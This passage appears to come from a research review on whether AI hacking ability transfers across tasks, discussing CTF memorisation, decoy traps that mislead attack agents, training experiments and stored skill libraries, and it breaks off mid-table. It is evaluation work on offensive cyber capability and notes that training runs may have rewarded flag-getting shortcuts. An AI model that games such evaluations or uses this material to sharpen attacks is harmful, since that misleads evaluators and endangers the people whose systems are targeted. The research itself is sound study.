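Honarvar and colleagues kept only challenges that earlier models already solved reliably, since making an unsolvable task harder would show nothing. That left two challenges from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF, which draws on a competition for high-school students. This selection limits what the experiment can show about memory, because models may rely more on memory when a challenge is too hard for them to work out. Rewriting the code in this way also leaves its behaviour and normally the flag unchanged, so a model that had memorised the flag could still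 submit it. A variant test should therefore change the flag as well.

### How to read a drop in score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 90% of a set of public challenges and 45% of their rewritten variants. If the variants are no harder, and the model solves whatever it doesn't remember at the 45% rate, then the share *m* of originals that it remembers satisfies

0.90 = *m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.45,

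which gives *m* ≈ 0.82. On these assumptions, the model remembered about four-fifths of the original answers.

But the argument depends mainly on the assumption that the variants are no harder, which the results from Evolve-CTF suggest is often false. A control would be to apply the same rewriting to new challenges that the model can't have seen. If scores on those also fall by half, the rewriting accounts for the whole drop, and there is no evidence that the model remembered the originals. If they fall only from 50% to 45%, the rewriting lowers scores by about 5 percentage points, and familiarity with the public originals is the most likely reason for the other 40 points of the drop on the public challenges. Honarvar and colleagues used only public challenges, so their experiment doesn't allow this comparison.

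Variants are also less informative than their number suggests. Suppose the evaluator wrote 10 variants of each of 20 challenges, for 200 tests in all. A model that understands a challenge will tend to solve most of its variants, and one that doesn't will fail most of them. Let *ρ* be the correlation between results on two variants of the same challenge, and let each result have variance *σ*². The sum of 10 independent results would have variance 10*σ*². With correlation, each of the 90 ordered pairs of different variants adds another *ρσ*², so at *ρ* = 0.5 the variance is 10*σ*² + 45*σ*² = 55*σ*², or 5.5 times as large. The 200 tests therefore carry as much information about the average score as

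200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 36

independent ones.

The 95% interval for the 45% score would run from about 38% to 52% with 200 independent tests, but from about 29% to 61% with 36. Writing more variants of each challenge hardly helps, because even 100 variants of each would give only as much information as about 40 independent tests. Using 40 challenges with five variants each would be much better, because those 200 tests would give as much information as about 67 independent ones.

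The same caution applies to the table above. Each single percentage comes from 1,040 runs, but these are repeated attempts by related models on only 16 challenges. The 90% intervals that Honarvar and colleagues report are about twice as wide as they would be for 1,040 independent runs, so they seem to reflect some of the dependence between runs. Sixteen mostly easy challenges are still a small basis for claims about CTF challenges in general.

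### The same network with new addresses

A challenge's surface can also include the network addresses of its machines. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing only those addresses would defeat an attacker. They used NetSecGame, a simulated company network in which a firewall separates office computers from servers. The agent starts on a random office computer and has 100 steps to reach the servers, find the target data and send it out of the network. The researchers made six versions that differed only in their address ranges. Agents that needed training on the game practised on five, and all agents were tested on the sixth.

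The study compared three families of agents. The first learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. The second also learned from reward but had some mechanism for handling new addresses. The third used a pretrained language model.

| Agent | Family | How it chose its actions | Wins on the sixth range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Baseline | Any valid action | 6.0% |
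| DQN, two versions | Ordinary learning | Learned from 12 features of the network | 2.1% and 3.1% |
| DDQN | Ordinary learning | Learned from a text description that included addresses | 0% |
| Reptile | Adaptation | DQN's features, plus practice on the new range | 2.8% |
| MAML | Adaptation | As Reptile, with a different training method | 40.0% |
| Conceptual | Abstraction | Replaced addresses with descriptions of each machine | 65.5% |
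| LLM-BERT | Language model | A language model analysed the situation and smaller trained models chose the action | 51.6% |
| ReAct | Language model | A language model did both, with no training on the game | 95.1% |

The agents that failed mostly got stuck scanning the network and seldom went on to break into machines or take data. For DDQN, the cause seems clear. When Lukáš and colleagues plotted its internal representations of the same situations under four address ranges, the points formed four separate clusters, so the agent had no basis for recognizing a situation when the addresses changed. The conceptual agent avoided this by design, because it represents a machine by its features, such as "a host with port 22 open", and never learns the address. However, it needed 331,000 training episodes.

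Dependence on addresses can't fully explain DQN's failure, because its 12 features don't include them. The reported results for DQN also conflict. Agents that practised and were tested on a single range won 25% or 35% of the time, depending on the version, which suggests a large drop, but Lukáš and colleagues also say that the simpler version did worse than random even on a familiar range. That version may never have learned the task well enough to have anything to transfer. For DDQN, they report a win rate on familiar ranges of 100% in one place and zero in another, so the size of its drop is uncertain.

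ReAct used gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI. Its instructions contained the rules of the game, examples of valid actions and its last ten moves. It won 250 of 263 games, and in 12 of the 13 losses it got stuck trying invalid actions. ReAct never trained on the five practice ranges, so its wins don't show transfer from them. It used something it had acquired before the experiment, which could be knowledge of how attacks proceed or a general ability to follow written rules. We can't tell which without a matched game unrelated to hacking.

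LLM-BERT is the better test of transfer because its smaller models learned from records of ReAct playing on the five practice ranges. It won 52.2% of games on a familiar range and 51.6% on the new one, so what it had learned didn't depend on particular addresses. This is still very near transfer, because the machines, their weaknesses and the firewall rules stayed the same. Lukáš and colleagues tested only one new range in one simulator, and they warn that the agents differed in computing cost, prior training and hand-built help. Changing addresses can expose a brittle policy, but an agent that passes this test might still be unable to attack a differently built network.

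### Challenges with decoys

Golinelli and colleagues use "contamination" in a different sense. In AgentLSD, it means that they plant false clues in the task itself, such as a link to a fake administration page, a false confirmation or a made-up flag format. The real flaw, its solution and the flag check don't change, so each clean challenge has a counterpart that differs only in the false clues. The agents weren't warned about these clues.

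Six models first attempted the 11 challenges without traps and captured 41% of the flags. Golinelli and colleagues then tested the three strongest of their five self-hosted models against 14 traps, one at a time, and GPT-5 against five of the most damaging ones. They report results for the five challenges that models solved most often, because a trap's effect can't be measured on a challenge that a model fails even without the trap.

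The traps more often slowed the models down than stopped them. Runs that still captured the flag typically took about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens (the units of text a model writes while thinking). In one case, a false error page added 39 turns to a challenge that Gemma-4 31B normally solved in about 10, though Gemma still succeeded every time. The traps had a much greater effect on the success of GPT-OSS 120B, the model behind ReAct in the NetSecGame study. Those that offered it a false goal or a tempting place to explore eliminated roughly half to two-thirds of its successes.

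The effect of a decoy seems to depend on how quickly the model gives up on it. DeepSeek-V4 Flash followed decoys in 57% of its runs, more than the other models, but solved the challenge about as often when it did (87%) as when it didn't (85%). GPT-OSS 120B followed them in 47% of its runs, and solved the challenge in 28% of those runs and 65% of the others. It also spent about 14 steps on decoy pages, while the other two models spent about four. These comparisons don't prove that the decoys caused the failures, since a model may be more likely to follow a decoy when its run is already going badly. Golinelli and colleagues also ran only five trials per combination, reported no significance tests and didn't check whether harmless additions to the page would have had some of the same effect.

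AgentLSD tests whether an ability survives misleading evidence, but a good result doesn't show where the ability came from. A model with real understanding would test a false clue and discard it, but one that worked through a fixed list of well-known attacks might do just as well because it would never look at the clue.

### Evidence from inside the network

All the language-model results above come from the models' behaviour (flags, logs and tool calls). The plot of DDQN's representations came closer to showing the mechanism, but it showed only a pattern. More direct evidence would come from finding a part of the network that several tasks share and switching it off.

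The researcher first records the network's internal activity while the model works on, for example, web, code-breaking and compiled-program challenges, and on ordinary programming tasks of similar difficulty. The researcher then looks for a component, such as a group of artificial neurons, that is active on all three kinds of cyber task and much less active on the programming tasks. An active component may have no effect on the answer, so the researcher disables it, often by fixing its output at its average value, and tests the model on challenges not used in the search.

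Suppose, with invented numbers, that disabling one component of a model lowers its success rate from 60% to 35% on web challenges and from 50% to 30% on code-breaking, but only from 70% to 68% on ordinary programming. If disabling randomly chosen components of the same size lowers each score by 2 points, the first component probably does something that both kinds of cyber task need. If programming had also fallen by 20 points, a loss of general ability would be the better explanation. A fall on web challenges alone would suggest a narrower skill.

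Even the clean result would need further checks, because the component might only handle the format of answers or the model's willingness to attempt hacking, which can also make scores on cyber tests correlate. A small drop wouldn't prove that the tasks share nothing, since other parts of a network can sometimes take over from the disabled one. Howe knew in advance which component to look for in his tiny models, but a researcher studying a large model would have to find it first. The researcher would also need access to the weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack.

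Finding that the model uses the same component for web challenges and code-breaking would also not show how it acquired that component. Training on web challenges might have built the component, which the model later used for code-breaking, or the model might have had it before practicing either task. To establish transfer, a researcher would have to compare the network before and after training on web challenges alone, and show that disabling whatever changed removes the gain on code-breaking.

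## Training experiments: practice on some tasks, test on others

A researcher can test for transfer without looking inside the network by training one copy of a model on some tasks, leaving another copy unchanged, and testing both on different tasks. The copies start identical, so if the trained one does better by more than chance would explain, the training caused the difference. This is the most direct evidence of transfer, because the researcher decides what the model practises. But the researcher doesn't control what the model learned before the experiment, so the result shows only the effect of the added practice.

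### How to measure transfer

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether practice on code-breaking helps with web challenges. The researcher keeps some web challenges out of all training to use as a test, and measures how many the untrained model solves as a baseline. The researcher then trains three copies of the model for equally long: one on code-breaking, one on other web challenges, and one on tasks unrelated to security that need the same tools, such as mathematics problems. Every copy takes the same test with the same instructions and number of attempts. The scores below are invented.

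| What the copy practised | Score on the web test |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 20% |
| Code-breaking | 35% |
| Other web challenges | 50% |
| Non-cyber tasks | 30% |

A simple measure is the *transfer ratio*, which divides the gain from practising other tasks by the gain from practising the target kind of task:

(35 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 0.5.

Practice on code-breaking raised the model's score on web challenges by 15 points, half the 30 points gained from practice on web challenges. But the copy that practised non-cyber tasks also gained 10 points, so only 5 of the 15 points are specific to cyber practice. That is about 0.17 of the gain from web practice (5/30). The other 10 points could come from anything that both kinds of training improve, such as using tools correctly.

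The ratio can mislead when its denominator is small. If practice on web challenges had raised the score only from 20% to 22%, a one-point gain from practice on code-breaking would also give 0.5. The ratio can also mislead when the test is easy, because if every kind of practice brings the score close to 100%, the ratio will be close to 1 whatever the model learned.

Detecting a small difference also requires a large test. With 100 test challenges, the 95% interval for the 5-point gap between 35% and 30% runs from about −8 to 18 points, treating the results as independent. The researcher would need about 670 challenges for the interval around an observed 5-point gap to exclude zero. Comparing the copies challenge by challenge can reduce this number. The researcher should also repeat the training, since two runs on the same data can produce models of different strength.

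None of the experiments below includes all four copies. Most compare a trained model with its baseline, which can show a gain but not whether it came from cyber skill or general ability.

### From generated ciphers to other tests

Muzsai and colleagues generated exercises from 50 families of cryptographic schemes, with 5,000 for training and 50 for testing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the training exercises by reinforcement learning for about 250 steps. At each step, the model attempted four exercises eight times each and could call a Python interpreter up to four times per attempt. The training method compared the eight attempts at an exercise and made the better ones more likely.

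A correct flag earned 1.0 points. The model could also earn 0.5 for code that ran without errors, 0.2 for a valid request to the interpreter and 0.1 for an answer in the right format. It practised only on easy exercises, because on harder ones it found the flag so rarely that it learned to earn only the smaller rewards.

Muzsai and colleagues report that pass@8 on unseen exercises rose from 0.35 to 0.88. They also report 0.10 for the same model with Python and no hints, and calculate a gain of 0.78 from that figure. The gain is large from either baseline, but the correct baseline is uncertain. The 0.35 can't be a score on the full test set of 50 exercises, because any such score would be a multiple of 0.02. It may be the baseline for the easy exercises alone, since they describe the scores after training as coming from the easy subset.

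The unseen exercises came from the same 50 families as the training exercises, so a memorised recipe for each cipher could explain the gain. Two outside tests were less like the training exercises. One used 120 challenges from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students that covers web applications, compiled programs and forensics as well as cryptography. The other, AICrypto, had 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography. The table shows pass@8 after three versions of the training, with the reported gain in brackets.

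| Training | Generated exercises | picoCTF | AICrypto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without hints | 0.88 | 0.08 (+0.01) | 0.03 (−0.01) |
| With hints | 0.90 | 0.18 (+0.11) | 0.04 (0.00) |
| Hints at first, then none | 0.90 | 0.18 (+0.11) | 0.19 (+0.15) |

The model that reached 0.88 was also the most reliable on the generated exercises, solving 24% of them in at least five of eight attempts, compared with 14% for the other two. But it gained almost nothing on either outside test, so doing well on the practised families did not predict transfer. With only one reported run of each version, chance could account for some of the differences.

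The gain on AICrypto probably doesn't reflect greater skill in cryptography. Each question had four to eight options. If one option is correct, a model that guessed at random eight times would answer 66% to 90% of the questions correctly at least once. The best trained model scored 19%, so most of its attempts must have failed for some reason other than a lack of cryptography knowledge. Muzsai and colleagues noticed that the base model and the other two versions tended to make up a wrong answer after reasoning. The mixed training may have reduced this tendency.

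Changes during training also suggest that the model learned to use its tools. At first it often wrote working code and then invented a result instead of running it. The share of code that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps. The share of answers in the right format rose from about 40% to nearly 80% in the first 50 steps. The share of exercises it solved rose more slowly, from 10% to 30% over the whole run. A model that stops inventing results will do better on any task that needs Python, which could explain the gains on picoCTF. Training another copy on mathematics problems with the same interpreter would test this explanation.

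PicoCTF was also a poor test for this agent. Of the 120 challenges, 95 came with files, such as compiled programs or recorded network traffic, that the agent could not process efficiently. That left few challenges on which practice in code-breaking could have made a difference.

### From one set of competitions to another

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave larger models more varied practice. They turned 658 challenges from 50 past competitions into working environments, had two openly available models attempt them, and kept 486 successful runs on 274 of the challenges. They then trained three sizes of another open model, Qwen3, to imitate those runs. To limit contamination, they removed three challenges that also appeared in the tests. The largest model, with 32 billion weights, improved on all three test collections.

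| Test | Level | Challenges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | High school | 91 | 65.9% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench | University | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Cybench | Professional | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| All | | 323 | 22.0% | 31.9% |

These are success rates on a single attempt, averaged over three tries. The gains amount to about 16 more solved challenges on InterCode-CTF, 11 on NYU CTF Bench and five on Cybench, so half of the overall gain came from InterCode-CTF's high-school challenges. The two smaller models also improved on all three tests, each by 5.6 points overall. The largest model's performance rose nearly in line with the number of training runs.

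This is good evidence that practice on some competitions helps with others, but much weaker evidence of transfer between kinds of hacking, because the practice and the tests covered the same six categories. The practice collection had 228 cryptography challenges and 21 web challenges. If Zhuo and colleagues had left one category at a time out of the practice and tested the model on it, we could tell whether cryptography practice helped with web challenges or whether each category improved mainly from its own examples.

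The models may also have learned general working habits. They imitated runs from DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, which scored 30.3% and 24.5% on the same tests, so at least one teacher was much stronger than the untrained student. A run could last 40 turns at a command line, and a student that copies how a stronger model keeps track of such a session should improve at other long tasks too. Researchers could test how much of the gain this explains by training the student to imitate the same teachers on ordinary programming.

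Some of the practice material may also have been poor examples of hacking. A run counted as successful if it produced the flag, and Milner and colleagues point out that nobody checked how the model had obtained the flag before using the run for training. The student may therefore have learned shortcuts along with real exploits.

Zhuo and colleagues also cite a result from before any training as evidence of transferable strategies. Qwen3-Coder solved 211 challenges in up to four attempts when they varied the port numbers, file locations and other incidental details of each challenge, compared with 169 when the details stayed fixed. Since the model had not yet been trained, the extra successes can't be transfer from practice. Resetting a challenge with new details gave the model another chance when the first environment had been set up wrongly.

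Training may not even require a working environment. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes training on runs in which one language model played the contestant and another imitated the computer's replies, using a published solution to keep those replies plausible. After imitating 9,464 of these simulated runs, a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model solved 33.4% of the same test challenges on real computers, slightly more than the CTF-Dojo model. Most of what the model learned probably came from the published solutions and the habits of the contestant model, since the simulated replies were only as accurate as the second model could make them.

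### What an agent gains from a little extra compute

An agent can improve without a stronger teacher. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an agent could improve using only its own attempts and feedback on whether the flag was right. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion weights, and divided 90 InterCode-CTF challenges into 54 for development and 36 for testing. With eight hours on one advanced graphics processor, costing less than $36, they raised the success rate on the test challenges from 0.58 to at least 0.81, a relative gain of more than 40%.

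That headline gain doesn't show transfer, because the agent used the extra compute on the test challenges themselves. In the most effective method, the model read the record of its failed attempt and rewrote its instructions before trying the same challenge again. The comparison was also between several attempts and one, so it shows that testing with a single attempt underestimates what an attacker could do to a target that allows unlimited retries. The agent may have learned nothing that would help on the next challenge.

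In another part of the study, Wei and colleagues did test transfer, by training the model on 33 successful runs it had produced on the development challenges. After five passes through these runs, the trained model did better than the original on the held-out challenges, whatever the number of attempts allowed. Because the runs came from the model itself, the training added no new knowledge of security. It more likely made the model use what it already knew more consistently. The held-out challenges came from the same high-school competition as the development challenges, so this was near transfer.

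Training for longer, to ten passes, made the model more likely to solve a development challenge on the first attempt but lowered its pass@*k* for larger *k* on both sets, because its attempts became more alike. For example, suppose one model solves each of two challenges half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both succeed on 50% of single attempts, but the first model's pass@8 is 99.6% and the second's is still 50%. A researcher comparing the same two models could therefore find positive transfer with one attempt and negative transfer with eight.

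Wei and colleagues also had the model redesign its own workflow, meaning the order in which it plans, reasons and uses tools. They chose workflows by their scores on the development challenges, and some scored higher than the original on a single attempt. Scores varied widely between redesigns because the success rate on 54 challenges was a noisy measure of which changes had helped.

### Security knowledge and general gains

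In the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Cisco's Foundation AI group tested a small model on both security and general tasks before and after training, which makes their study closer to a controlled experiment. The model first learned from a large body of security text and from two million worked examples. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on a mixture of security, mathematics and instruction-following tasks. The table compares the model just before and just after the reinforcement learning.

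| Test | What the model does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-ATE | Identify attackers' techniques from a description | 39.4% | 49.1% |
| CTIBench-RCM | Classify known software flaws | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| CWE-Prediction | Classify recent software flaws | 64.4% | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Security | Answer general security questions | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| CTI-Reasoning | Answer security questions that take several steps | 44.0% | 41.1% |
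| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | 33.1% | 43.3% |
| HotpotQA | Combine facts from several documents | 9.6% | 54.8% |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | 82.3% | 79.9% |

The two flaw-classification tests are the best evidence of a reusable skill. CWE-Prediction uses mostly 2025 entries, chosen so that the model would not have seen them, and the model gained about as much there (6.0 points) as on the older flaws (5.8 points). If it had been remembering answers, it would have gained less on the recent ones. But the training mixture is proprietary, and if it included the same kind of classification, the model improved on new examples of a task it had practised.

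The score drops on two security tests are too small to interpret. MMLU-Security has 100 questions and CTI-Reasoning has 200, so a change of two or three points could easily be chance. CTIBench-ATE has 60 items, so the size of its gain is also uncertain.

The median change was 0.4 points across all ten security tests and 10.2 points across the nine general tests with scores from before and after training. Yang and colleagues attribute the largest gains, on questions that require combining documents, mainly to better instruction-following rather than to new knowledge. Because the training mixed security with other material, we can't say that security practice caused the general gains or that general practice caused the security ones. But a rise in a security score after "security training" may have little to do with security. Like the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, the security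 tests measure knowledge and analysis rather than the ability to carry out attacks. Milner and colleagues cite a large benchmark, CAIBench, whose results suggest that security knowledge doesn't translate into an ability to attack or defend.

### From repairing software to attacking it

Practice on a related skill sometimes seems to help very little. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested three models that other researchers had trained to repair bugs in real software projects. Repairing bugs and reproducing security flaws both require finding the relevant code in a large project. Yet each repair model reproduced at most 2.0% of the flaws in CyberGym, while Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, reproduced 17.9%. The repair models used OpenHands, the agent software their developers had optimised them for, so unfamiliar tools can't explain the difference.

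A repair usually means changing one part of the code, whereas CyberGym requires an input that travels from the program's entry point to the flaw and triggers it. A model can be good at repairing code without ever having practised constructing such inputs.

This result doesn't show that repair practice has no effect, though. Wang and colleagues did not test the specialists' original models, so repair practice might have quadrupled the score from 0.5% or lowered it from 5%. The specialists, with 32 billion weights each, were also probably much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4. Low scores can also come from habits unrelated to security. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose model, reproduced only about 2.5% of the flaws, largely because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation.

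Two other comparisons in the study suggest that general ability contributed a lot to CyberGym scores. On a sample of 300 flaws, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when it could reason at length, with no additional training. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in two agents built for general programming and two built for CTF challenges. All four had similar success rates, so tools and instructions designed for CTF challenges gave no clear advantage on real flaws.

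These scores are from 2025 and don't show what frontier models can do now. Anthropic and other developers have since adopted CyberGym to assess new models, and by 2026 Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for vulnerability discovery. But we can't tell from later scores whether repair practice transfers, because developers train frontier models on far more than repair.

### From one simulated network to another

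Some attack agents don't use language models and are instead small networks trained from scratch in a simulator. They usually can't even run in a different simulator, because simulators describe machines differently and offer different actions. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained such agents in a simulator called CyberWheel and moved them to two others without further training.

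Their method has two parts. The first is a hand-written translator that describes each machine by how far the attack on it has progressed, whether the agent can reach it and whether it is the target. The agent chooses a machine to attack, and the translator converts that choice into an action the new simulator accepts. The second part is an encoder, a small network trained to make observations from the two simulators hard to tell apart. The CyberWheel column below gives the scores of the agents that moved to NetSecGame, the game Lukáš and colleagues used for their test of new addresses.

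| Agent | CyberWheel (practised) | NetSecGame | CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | – | 0.2% | 0% |
| No translator | 21.7% | 13.5% | – |
| Translator | 99.1% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Translator and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% | 100% |

The translated agents won nearly half of their NetSecGame attempts without having practised there, so some of what they learned in CyberWheel was useful in another simulator. Saika and colleagues emphasise that the encoder reduced the performance gap between the two simulators from 51.7 points to 15.3. But the gap shrank because the agent became much worse at CyberWheel, not because it became better at NetSecGame. An agent trained directly in NetSecGame would have been a better comparison.

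In CyberBattleSim, whose observations differ more from CyberWheel's, the agent needed the encoder to succeed. With only the translator, it took over no machines, while random choices took over an average of 2.6. With both, it took over the required eight machines in all 20 attempts. Some of this success may be due to the translator, which contains its designers' knowledge of how an attack proceeds. The random agent chose from the simulator's own actions, and having it choose through the translator instead would have shown how much that knowledge achieves by itself.

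The evidence about real systems is much weaker. Saika and colleagues compared their agents with one running on an emulated network of virtual machines, where the attacks act on working services. They measured how often each agent used five types of action and compared these distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence from the agent on the emulated network was 0.085 or 0.087 for translated agents and 0.111 for an untranslated one, so the translated agents' mix of actions was slightly closer to that agent's. But an agent could use the right mix in the wrong order or against the wrong machines, and the researchers report no success rate on the emulated network.

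### Small models and similar tasks

The language models in these training experiments had 8 to 32 billion weights, and it is hard to predict whether frontier models would gain more or less from the same practice. In CTF-Dojo, the largest model gained nearly twice as many points as the two smaller ones, which suggests that stronger models may transfer more. But small models also make more basic mistakes that practice can correct. Frontier models already run their code and give answers in the requested format, so they have less to gain from the kind of improvement Muzsai and colleagues saw early in training.

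Most of the measured transfer was also between similar tasks. Models practised on some CTF challenges and improved on others, or moved from one simulated network to another with the same general goal. The CyberGym result involves less similar tasks, but it has no baseline. None of these experiments trained a language model on CTF challenges and then tested it on a cyber range, where the gains from short exercises might be much smaller.

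It can also be hard to tell whether practice taught a skill or made an existing one easier to use. The 33 runs in the experiment by Wei and colleagues contained only things the model could already do. An attacker benefits either way, but the difference matters for a warning. If a few examples bring out an existing ability, the untrained model was more dangerous than its test score suggested, and the evaluator should have tried such training before relying on the score.

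Frontier developers are best placed to run a more informative experiment because they have the models, the training data and the compute. A developer's account of where a model's hacking ability came from, such as Anthropic's for Mythos Preview, does not replace a comparison with a control. A developer could take a model from before its final training and train one copy on CTF challenges excluding all web challenges, a second on web challenges, and a third on an equal amount of ordinary programming. Testing all three and the original on new web challenges would give a transfer ratio with a control. Testing them on flaws in real software and on a cyber range would show how far any gain extends.

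## Written skills that agents carry from task to task

An agent can also learn from practice by storing written skills, without further training. The effect of these skills is easier to isolate than the effect of a change in the weights, because a researcher can delete the skills and run the same agent again.

### From a finished task to a stored procedure

*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one skill from its creation to its reuse. An agent first configured Apache, a widely used web server, to log visits and limit connections. A language model then divided the record of the run into subtasks, picked out what had worked and could be reused, and wrote it up as a skill for setting up Apache. On a second Apache task, the agent retrieved the skill, but the usual command for starting a service was missing. The agent used another command, and the system added it to the skill.

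The third task came from a different benchmark. The agent had to set up a server that accepted files uploaded with Git, a version-tracking tool, and published them on the web. It used the Apache skill for the web part, worked out the rest itself, and tested the result by uploading a file and requesting the page. Without the skill, the agent built a small web server but didn't make it persistent or check the final page. This was near transfer, since all three tasks needed a working web server. Liu and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reuse succeeds.

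The hardest step in writing a skill is deciding what to leave out. *CODESKILL* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model two or three related records and asks it to write a skill only if the same pattern recurs in them. The system also tells the model to leave out the names of projects, files and variables, and any values that occurred only once.

Leftover details in a skill can cause errors even when the skill is relevant. In one case from *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), a skill for automating software builds included a template that put files in a particular folder. The task named a different folder. The agent followed that instruction when it worked without the skill, but with the skill it copied the template's folder, and its score fell from 100 to 12.5.

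The agent must also find the right skill. A common method compares a description of the new task with a short description of each stored skill and loads the closest matches. Liu and colleagues instead had a separate agent search the library and read the candidate skills first. On hard tasks, loading a library that the agent was still building raised scores on some tasks and lowered them on others. The gains added 3.3 points to the average score, and the losses took away 6.7. With the search, the gains and losses were 6.0 points each.

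### Measuring what a skill adds

The basic measurement compares an agent's performance on the same tasks with and without the skill. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a third condition, in which the agent receives the raw record of the earlier task. If the agent does just as well with the record as with the skill, writing up the skill added nothing.

Researchers can also test why an agent behaves differently when given skills. The cause may just be longer instructions, so they can replace the skills with irrelevant text of the same length or with randomly chosen skills. They can also remove only the procedures that should matter. *EngramBench* (2026) does this by cutting a library from 20 skills to three basic ones, although a drop in score could then also reflect the smaller amount of text. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) compares giving the agent a suitable skill with leaving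 it to find one in an installed library, which shows how much of the benefit depends on finding the right skill.

The result still applies only to the system tested. *CTIFoundry* (2026) tested an agent on threat intelligence, the defensive work of identifying attackers and their methods. The agent's average score was 0.610 without skills or special search tools. Skills alone raised it to 0.672, and tools alone raised it to 0.746. With both, the score was 0.829, so the skills added 0.062 without the tools and 0.083 with them.

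### When stored skills help

*Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters how much of a task each skill covers. One agent wrote a skill after every task, while another divided each task into subtasks and wrote a skill after every subtask. Both stored skills as either text or program code. The table shows average success for 11 models on 809 tasks involving everyday apps, office documents and data science.

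| What each skill covered | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole task | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| One subtask | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

Skills drawn from whole tasks made one agent worse, while skills drawn from subtasks made another slightly better. Because the two agents also worked differently, Feng and colleagues gave the whole-task agent the subtask skills. It did better with them than with its own skills on all three benchmarks, which suggests that the subtask skills themselves were better. This is probably because two tasks seldom match from start to finish but often share a step, which fits Thorndike and Woodworth's proposal that transfer depends on shared elements.

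Some individual effects were much larger than the averages. On the everyday-app tasks, code skills from whole tasks lowered the success rate of Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro from 68.1% to 52.3%, while code skills from subtasks raised it from 68.3% to 77.5%.

Feng and colleagues also propose a score for predicting which skills will be useful:

utility = specificity × abstractness.

Specificity is the probability that a skill is at least as similar to its closest task as two randomly chosen tasks are to each other, so a vague skill that resembles no task scores low. Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's relevance spreads over the tasks. A skill that is equally relevant to 10 of 100 tasks and negligibly relevant to the rest has an abstractness of 0.1, and a skill that fits only one task scores low.

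Feng and colleagues sorted tasks by the utility of the skills the agent retrieved. The subtask agent's success rate rose from 22.8% in the lowest group to 31.0% in the highest. Part of this difference could arise because typical tasks are easier both to solve and to match with a skill, so they split each library in half by utility and reran the same tasks. The high-utility half worked better. But calculating the utility score requires descriptions of the tasks the agent will face, so an evaluator could use it for a known test but not for targets an attacker has yet to choose.

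In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark in which practice should help. Each of its 24 groups has five practice tasks and five test tasks set in the same business. The researchers invented rules that a model could not already know, such as when an invoice expires, spread them across the practice tasks and combined them differently in the test tasks. Four agents improved by 5.2 to 16.4 points after studying the practice tasks with their correct answers and writing a skill. But the researchers kept a group of tasks only if practice raised a trial agent's score by roughly 10 to 30 points, so we can't tell from these gains how often written skills help in general.

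Skills usually failed to transfer between business areas when the agent had learned them from correct answers. Zhou and colleagues took one group of tasks each from customer management, business planning and finance, and tested the skills learned on each group on the other two. Five of the six scores fell, by up to 5.0 points. When the agent had learned from scores on its own attempts instead, three of the six rose, by up to 6.5 points, and none fell by more than 1.0.

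Zhou and colleagues conclude from four detailed cases that a reusable rule should specify which evidence triggers it, which parts of the answer it changes and when it stops applying. Agents often left out when the rule stops applying. In one group of court administration tasks, an agent noticed that certain fees were missing from several practice answers and wrote a rule never to charge them, although fees depended on the jurisdiction and the date. With its skill, the agent scored 73.9% when it repeated the practice tasks but 39.8% on new ones. Without the skill, it scored 48.4% on the new tasks. A hacking skill could fail in the same way if the agent recorded a successful attack but not the software version or settings that made it possible.

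Liu and colleagues tested transfer on command-line work, which is closer to hacking. They built a library from 48 practice tasks, froze it and used it on 89 tasks from another benchmark. Success rates rose by 7.8 points for GPT-5.2, 5.8 for GPT-5.4 mini and 1.4 for GPT-5.5. The system used correct solutions to the practice tasks to help judge what to store, so the agent did not learn from its own experience alone. A library of about 10,000 public skills did less well, changing success rates by +3.7, +4.0 and −1.7 points respectively. Related practice seems to have mattered more than the size of the library.

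GPT-5.5 gained least in that experiment, but stronger models do not always gain less from written skills. In the business tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score before practice and the largest gain. The invented rules in those tasks may explain the difference, because even a strong model had to learn them, whereas GPT-5.5 probably already knew much of what the command-line library contained. GPT-5.5's result also excludes four tasks that OpenAI's cyber-risk filter blocked, including recovering a password and cracking a protected file.

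### A negative result in offensive security

Chacko, Hugglestone and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, looked for similar gains on CTF challenges. They reanalysed an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 challenges three times at each of four levels of documentation, for 180 runs. The model and its hacking tools stayed the same. The documentation included lessons from earlier debugging sessions and attack templates that people had written.

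| Documentation | Length in tokens | Runs that solved the challenge |
|---|---|---|
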